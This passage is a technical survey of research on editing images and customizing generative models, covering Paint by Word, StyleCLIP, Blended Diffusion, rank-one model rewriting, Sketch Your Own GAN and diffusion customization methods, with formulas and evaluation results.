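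Moving a cat towards "evil" gave it longer ears and gleaming eyes in some samples, and moving it towards "minimal" made it flat and cartoon-like. The results for running shoes were less predictable, since moving them towards "evil" made them warmer and brighter. Osmany presents these results as pictures, without a user study, and calls one of her interpretations subjective.

Osmany's system and Paint by Word are both meant for editing images with abstract words, but Osmany's needs a new set of example images for each word and changes the whole picture. It uses neither CLIP nor a mask. Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, including Bau, also tried to get past fixed word lists. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (2021), they built an open-ended vocabulary of the visual concepts in a GAN.

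### Faster edits and real photographs

Running a new search for every edit is slow. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of combining CLIP with StyleGAN2. The first resembles Paint by Word without the mask. It searches for a new code by gradient descent, with penalties for moving far from the original code and for changing a person's identity, and takes 98 seconds per edit. The second trains a small network for one text, such as "curly hair". Training takes 10 to 12 hours, but each edit then takes 75 milliseconds.

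The third method is closer to GAN Dissection. It changes one channel at a time in 100 pairs of pictures and records how CLIP's embedding of the picture moves. After about four hours of this preparation, the system can pick the channels whose effects point in the same direction as a new text and apply the edit in 72 milliseconds. A threshold sets how many channels are changed. With a high threshold, "grey hair" changes only the hair, but a lower one also adds wrinkles because CLIP associates both with age.

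StyleCLIP works on real photographs after inversion, but it has no brush. It is also limited to subjects for which a good generator exists.

A year later, Avrahami, Lischinski and Fried, in *Blended Diffusion for Text-driven Editing of Natural Images*, combined a mask, free text and real photographs. They replaced the GAN with a diffusion model and kept CLIP as the guide. They first tried a background penalty like the one in Paint by Word. With a low weight on the penalty, the whole picture changed. Raising the weight kept the requested object from appearing and still didn't preserve the background perfectly.

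Their solution was to stop asking the model to preserve the background. At each denoising step, they keep the text-guided result inside the mask and replace everything outside it with the original photograph, with noise added to the same level:

$$x_{t-1} = x_{\text{text}} \odot m + x_{\text{photo}} \odot (1-m)$$

The join may look wrong at first, but the next denoising step smooths it. A final step restores the photograph's original pixels outside the mask, so the background is preserved exactly.

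Avrahami and colleagues also ran into adversarial examples. They scored several warped copies of the picture at each step and averaged the gradients, rather than using CMA-ES. A change that raises the score on every copy is more likely to be a real change in what the picture shows.

They compared their method with Paint by Word on six of the earlier paper's own examples, including the blue fire engine, because its code was not available. People rated the results from 1 to 5:

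| Method | Realism | Background preserved | Match with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint by Word | 3.31 | 3.25 | 3.14 |
| Blended Diffusion | 3.93 | 4.73 | 4.63 |

Six pictures are too few to show how large the advantage is in general, and Avrahami and colleagues call the study preliminary. The background result is hardly in doubt, since their method copies the background. The method takes about 30 seconds to make one picture, and they make several and use CLIP to rank them. CLIP also introduces errors, as when the system was given the text "rubber toy" and drew a sign with the word "rubber" on it.

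### Editing by instruction in 2025 and 2026

Most newer systems no longer run a search for each edit. *InstructPix2Pix* (2023) trained a diffusion model on synthetic examples of edits, each with a written instruction. The trained model takes a picture and an instruction and produces the edited picture without any optimization for that image.

The survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field has expanded from diffusion models to autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, and to systems that combine the two. Developers now often use CLIP scores to throw out training examples in which the edited picture does not match the instruction.

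These systems can follow far more complicated requests than Paint by Word could, but they can still change things the user wanted to keep. *SR-Edit* (2026) tested several editors on 497 edits, most of them local. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit 2511 received an overall judge score of 3.84, compared with 2.69 for InstructPix2Pix, but its pictures differed more from the originals. Its typical error was about 46 brightness levels (a PSNR of 14.92 dB), compared with 38 (16.58 dB) for InstructPix2Pix. Some of that difference may come from making the requested changes more fully rather than from damaging the background.

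An add-on called SpotEdit raised the Qwen model's PSNR to 16.55 dB and its judge score to 3.91. It estimates which parts of the picture should stay the same and reuses the model's internal features for them, much as Paint by Word held w₀ fixed. Unlike Paint by Word, which took the region from the user, SpotEdit infers it.

Brushes remain useful when a region is hard to describe in words. Xu, Yong and colleagues (2026), in *MaskFlow*, give the example of infographics, which may contain many similar labels. They also note that mask-based editors can leave visible seams or fill the region in a style that doesn't suit the picture.

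MaskFlow trains an existing editor, either Qwen-Image or FLUX.2, to work with a mask throughout generation. Inside the mask, the picture at noise level σ is the usual mixture of image and noise. Outside, the noise level is lower, at σ^1.5. Halfway through, at σ = 0.5, the masked region is half noise while the background is only about 35% noise, which makes the surroundings that the edit must match clearer. After each step, a separate calculation smooths the boundary. Xu and colleagues report better results than competing methods on both photographs and infographics. Their test prompts omit the object's location because the mask already specifies it.

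## Sketch Your Own GAN: changing the generator itself with a few drawings

GANPaint and Paint by Word edit one picture at a time. To get a hundred pictures of standing cats, a user would have to repeat the edit a hundred times, while changing the generator's weights once would have the same effect on all of them. But a generator has millions of weights, and users can't tell which ones control whether a cat sits or stands.

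### Rewriting one rule in one layer

A year before the sketching method, Bau, Liu and colleagues found a way to make such a change by treating one layer as a memory (*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, 2020). The layer's input at one position in the picture is a key k, for example a list of 512 numbers. Similar things have similar keys, so the tops of towers in different churches have nearly the same key. The layer multiplies the key by its weight matrix W to get a value, v = Wk, which later layers turn into a small patch of the picture.

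To attach a new value v\* to a key k\*, the team looked for weights that satisfy W₁k\* = v\* exactly and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible. The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}$$

W₀ is the old matrix. K holds all the keys as columns, and C = KKᵀ summarizes how the keys usually vary. Λ is a column of numbers that sets how much each row changes. The update has rank one, meaning every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same row.

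The factor C⁻¹ makes the change depend less on whatever most keys have in common. Suppose keys had only two numbers, the first usually large and the second usually small, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For k\* = (1, 1), C⁻¹k\* is (0.01, 1). A key of (0, 1), which shares the unusual part of k\*, then gets 99% of the requested change, while a key of (1, 0) gets 1%. Real layers do more than multiply, so the team found Λ by optimization, but they still used this formula for the direction of the change.

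In the interface, the user copies an object from one generated picture and pastes it into another, for example putting a rider's helmet on a horse's head. The user then marks a few more horses' heads to show where the new rule should apply. One change takes about eight seconds on a single GPU, after which the generator draws hats on horses in many poses.

The method was also more precise than switching off units. A church generator had learned to reproduce watermarks from its training photographs, and in 1,000 of its images the team counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Switching off 30 text units, as in GAN Dissection, left 6 watermarks. Switching off 60 left 4 and began to distort the churches, while the rank-one update removed all the watermarks.

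The update also works in other kinds of network. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, including Bau, 2021) used it to make an image classifier treat snowy roads as ordinary roads after a single example. In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and two co-authors applied it to language models in a method called ROME. In ROME, the key represents a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and the value represents the information the model retrieves about it, so one update can make the model generate text that places the tower in Rome.

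### Training a generator against drawings

Sheng-Yu Wang of Carnegie Mellon University led the Sketch Your Own GAN project, with Bau and Jun-Yan Zhu. Copying and pasting is an awkward way to specify a pose, and they point out that a quick sketch describes a shape or a layout much more easily than a collage of parts from different images.

Ordinary GAN training doesn't work here, even with plenty of drawings, because a generator trained to match sketches would produce sketches. The team therefore put a translator between the generator and the discriminator. This is PhotoSketch, an existing network that turns a photograph into a line drawing. In the first loss, F is PhotoSketch, G is the generator and y is one of the user's sketches:

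$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sketch}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D_Y(F(G(z))))]$$

The discriminator D_Y is trained to distinguish the user's drawings from PhotoSketch's drawings of generated photographs. The generator can lower the loss only by making photographs whose outlines resemble what the user drew. F stays fixed during training. If it could change too, it might learn to turn any photograph into the user's sketch, and the loss could fall without the generator improving.

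With this loss alone, the pictures quickly lost quality and variety, since an image can have the right outline and still look nothing like a photograph. A second discriminator, D_X, compares the generated photographs with the real ones that the original generator learned from:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_X(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D_X(G(z)))]$$

The full objective is

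$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sketch}} + 0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$$

The weight of 0.7 balances two losses. The sketch loss narrows the generator to one pose, while the image loss on its own would pull it back towards the full range of poses in the real cat photographs. For faces, a weight of 0.5 worked better.

### Why only the mapping network changes

StyleGAN2, the generator used here, consists of a mapping network, which turns the random numbers z into w, and a synthesis network, which turns w into a picture. The numbers in z always follow the same bell curve, whatever the training photographs contain. The mapping network reshapes that curve, and so determines how often each kind of picture appears.

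Wang and colleagues changed only the mapping network. A horse generator can already draw horses with riders, so it doesn't need to learn a new shape. If one code in twenty originally produced a rider, the new mapping network only has to send the other nineteen to points in w space where the synthesis network draws riders. When the team trained the whole generator instead, the output had severe artifacts.

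This choice also keeps older editing tools usable. Because the synthesis network is unchanged, each w still produces the same picture as before, and a step in a given direction still has the same kind of effect. Other researchers had used a method called GANSpace to find directions in the original cat generator, including one that adds fur. The team applied these directions to the new generator, where they worked without a new search.

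The method can also edit real photographs. The team uses inversion to find the photograph's z in the original generator, then feeds the same z to the generator trained on sketches of standing cats. This produces an image of the cat standing, with its colouring and background largely intact. The "add fur" edit still works on the result. The inversion has to find z rather than w, because w enters after the part of the generator that changed and would reproduce the original pose. The evidence for this application is a few example pictures.

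### Tests with 30 sketches

Measuring success requires photographs of what the user wanted, which a real user doesn't have, so the team built four artificial tasks that included them. They used PhotoSketch to turn photographs of horses, cats and churches into sketches, and picked 30 with a similar shape and pose for each task. They then selected 2,500 target photographs by hand from the 10,000 whose outlines were closest to those sketches. They never gave the generator these photographs as targets.

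They scored each generator by FID. To calculate it, a network trained to classify images, called Inception, turns every picture into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features in the generated set (g) and the target set (t):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term is large if the average picture is wrong, and the second is large if the pictures vary too little, too much or in the wrong ways. The target set contains only the desired pose, so a generator that makes perfectly realistic cats still scores badly if most of them are in another pose, such as lying down.

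The baselines also used 30 sketches, but no training. They generated a million images, found the 10,000 that best matched the sketches, and added the difference between those images' average code and the overall average to every w. In the table, "shifted" means that training also moved the sketches at random as data augmentation.

| Task | Original | Best baseline | One sketch | 30 sketches | 30 sketches, shifted |
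|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse with rider | 50.43 | 46.00 | 29.25 | 27.50 | 19.94 |
| Horse on a side | 42.24 | 43.52 | 41.50 | 29.62 | 30.39 |
| Standing cat | 58.71 | 54.04 | 44.68 | 33.94 | 36.73 |
| Gabled church | 32.64 | 19.71 | 26.88 | 16.70 | 21.35 |

With 30 sketches, the method clearly improved on the original generator in all four tasks. A single sketch was less dependable. It helped a lot with riders but did almost nothing for horses seen from the side, where five sketches (41.61) also barely helped. For riders, five sketches did worse than one (33.11), so the result may depend a good deal on which sketches the user draws, or on chance in training. On the church task, the simple baseline beat the version with shifted sketches.

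These scores somewhat overstate the method's performance. The team saved generators at different points in training and reported the one with the best FID on the same 2,500 target photographs. A user without those photographs would have to choose by eye. The baselines had no training steps to choose from, so this selection helped only the trained generators. The sketches also came from PhotoSketch itself, so D_Y compared drawings in a single style.

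Two variations show where the improvement came from. In the first, the team trained only a single shift that was applied to every w. This achieved between 58% and 93% of the improvement that the full method got without shifted sketches. The baselines also moved every code by the same amount, so much of the gain over them came from learning a better shift. In the second, the team removed the image loss. The score for riders stayed at 27.39, but the score for standing cats rose from 33.94 to 50.09.

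The new generators lost variety even with the image loss. The team measured precision, the share of generated images that are close to some target photograph, and recall, the share of target photographs that are close to some generated image. For standing cats without shifted sketches, precision rose from 0.21 to 0.65, but recall fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The new generator no longer made many of the standing cats that the original could make. With shifted sketches, recall was 0.41. The less varied generator nonetheless had the better FID, so FID alone is not enough to choose a generator when variety matters. The horse generator lost less variety, and the church generator lost almost none.

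### Hand-drawn sketches and failures

The team also tested the method on ordinary people's drawings of cats and horses from the Quickdraw collection. They had no matching target photographs, so they judged the results by eye. A single drawing was enough when it was a clean outline of a simple pose, such as a cat's head. Abstract drawings and complicated poses often failed, although using three or four similar sketches fixed some of these failures. Shifting the sketches during training was essential for the Quickdraw sketches, though it had helped in only one of the four artificial tasks.

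More skilled drawings did not necessarily work better. The method could not match a horse drawn by Picasso or the sleeping cat that the psychologist Fred Attneave drew in 1954. Wang and colleagues suspect that the horse failed because of Picasso's distinctive style and the cat because of its complex pose. PhotoSketch may be part of the problem, since a user's drawing has to resemble the ones PhotoSketch makes.

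Training takes more than 30,000 steps, so users can't watch the generator respond as they sketch, which was nearly possible with the 2020 interface. It also requires the original training photographs, which the makers of a generator may not release. The team tried replacing the image loss with a penalty on changes to the weights, which doesn't need the photographs. Combined with shifted sketches, this came close to matching the image loss for riders (21.99), but not for standing cats (48.84). A line drawing contains no colour or texture, so the user can't control either. The team suggested colour scribbles as another possible input.

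### Warping shapes the generator has never drawn

The same three researchers addressed several of these limits a year later in *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022). The user drags points on a handful of generated pictures, for instance to stretch a cat's ears into a rabbit's. Training then adjusts the generator until the codes that generated those pictures produce the warped versions instead.

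This time the team changed the synthesis network and kept the mapping network fixed. Changing which codes the mapping network produces would not have helped, because no latent code w produces a cat with rabbit ears. The team confirmed this by searching for a code that reproduced one heavily warped cat, but the search only made the eyes bigger.

Changing the generator to fit ten pictures could easily spoil all the other pictures it makes. As in the Progressive GAN, early layers set the shapes and later layers set the surface detail, so the team kept each picture's code for the early layers and used random codes for the later ones. From one warped cat, they could then generate any number of cats with the same warp and different fur. The update has the same form as the 2020 one, a low-rank matrix added to one layer. The team used rank 50 because rank 1 and rank 5 left the ears blurred.

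Training took 20 minutes for 256 by 256 images and needed no original photographs. Four to six edited pictures worked nearly as well as ten. Each new generator is stored as its difference from the old one, which takes up about 0.6 MB. Users can combine several generators by adding these differences, with a slider for each. The team also added a colour version, in which the user paints over a region such as the sky.

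### Customizing diffusion models

Diffusion models can follow written requests for a pose or a colour, but they can't draw a particular person's dog without further training. In *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022) taught a model to draw such specific subjects from as few as four photographs. The team included Zhu but not Bau or Wang.

The team again had to choose which weights to change. When they retrained the whole model, the layers that connect the text to the picture changed the most, although they hold only 5% of the weights. Their method, Custom Diffusion, changes only the two matrices that take in the text in each of those layers. Training takes 250 steps, or about six minutes on two GPUs. It also uses 200 ordinary captioned pictures, which serve a similar purpose to the image loss. Without them, a model that had learned the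 word "moongate" (a circular garden gate) drew gates when asked for a moon.

To combine two separately trained concepts, the team solves for a matrix that gives the required outputs for the new words exactly and changes the outputs for about 1,000 other captions as little as possible. The rank-one update solves the same type of problem. Computing the matrix takes about two seconds.

Bau, by then at Northeastern University, worked on continuous controls. In *Concept Sliders* (2023), Rohit Gandikota, Bau and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common technique that adds a product of two thin matrices to a layer's weights:

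$$W = W_0 + \alpha BA$$

Training finds B and A, and the user then sets the strength α with a slider. A slider can be trained from text prompts or from a few before-and-after pictures. With pictures, training pushes the model towards the "after" pictures when α is positive and towards the "before" pictures when it is negative. The team used the same procedure to copy controls from StyleGAN into a diffusion model.

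Wang, Bau and Zhu worked together again on *Customizing Text-to-Image Models with a Single Image Pair* (Jones, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which deals with style, something their sketches could not convey. The user supplies one picture and an artist's version of it. A model trained on the artist's version alone tends to copy its subject along with its style. The team therefore trained one LoRA to reproduce the original picture and a second that, combined with the first, reproduces the artist's version. They then discarded the first and kept the second, which ideally contains only the style.

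All of these methods require the user to know what to ask for. *SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a prompt such as "toy" and looks for ways the model's pictures of it vary. It generates about 5,000 images, turns them into CLIP embeddings, and finds the directions in which the embeddings differ most. Each direction becomes a slider. Finding 64 of them takes less than two hours on one GPU. In a comparison of image grids, people judged the SliderSpace pictures more diverse than the model's ordinary output 72.4% of the time.

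That model was distilled, which means it compresses many denoising steps into a few. Distillation tends to reduce variety, and Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, trace the loss to the first step. Using the slower original model for that step alone restored the variety while keeping most of the speed.

Zhu's group has continued to look for ways to customize models without examples of the finished result. *Customizing Generative Image Models* (Kumari, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Zhu supervised, uses other forms of supervision where such examples are scarce. It adds a loss that keeps the output close to real images, as D_X did in the sketching method.
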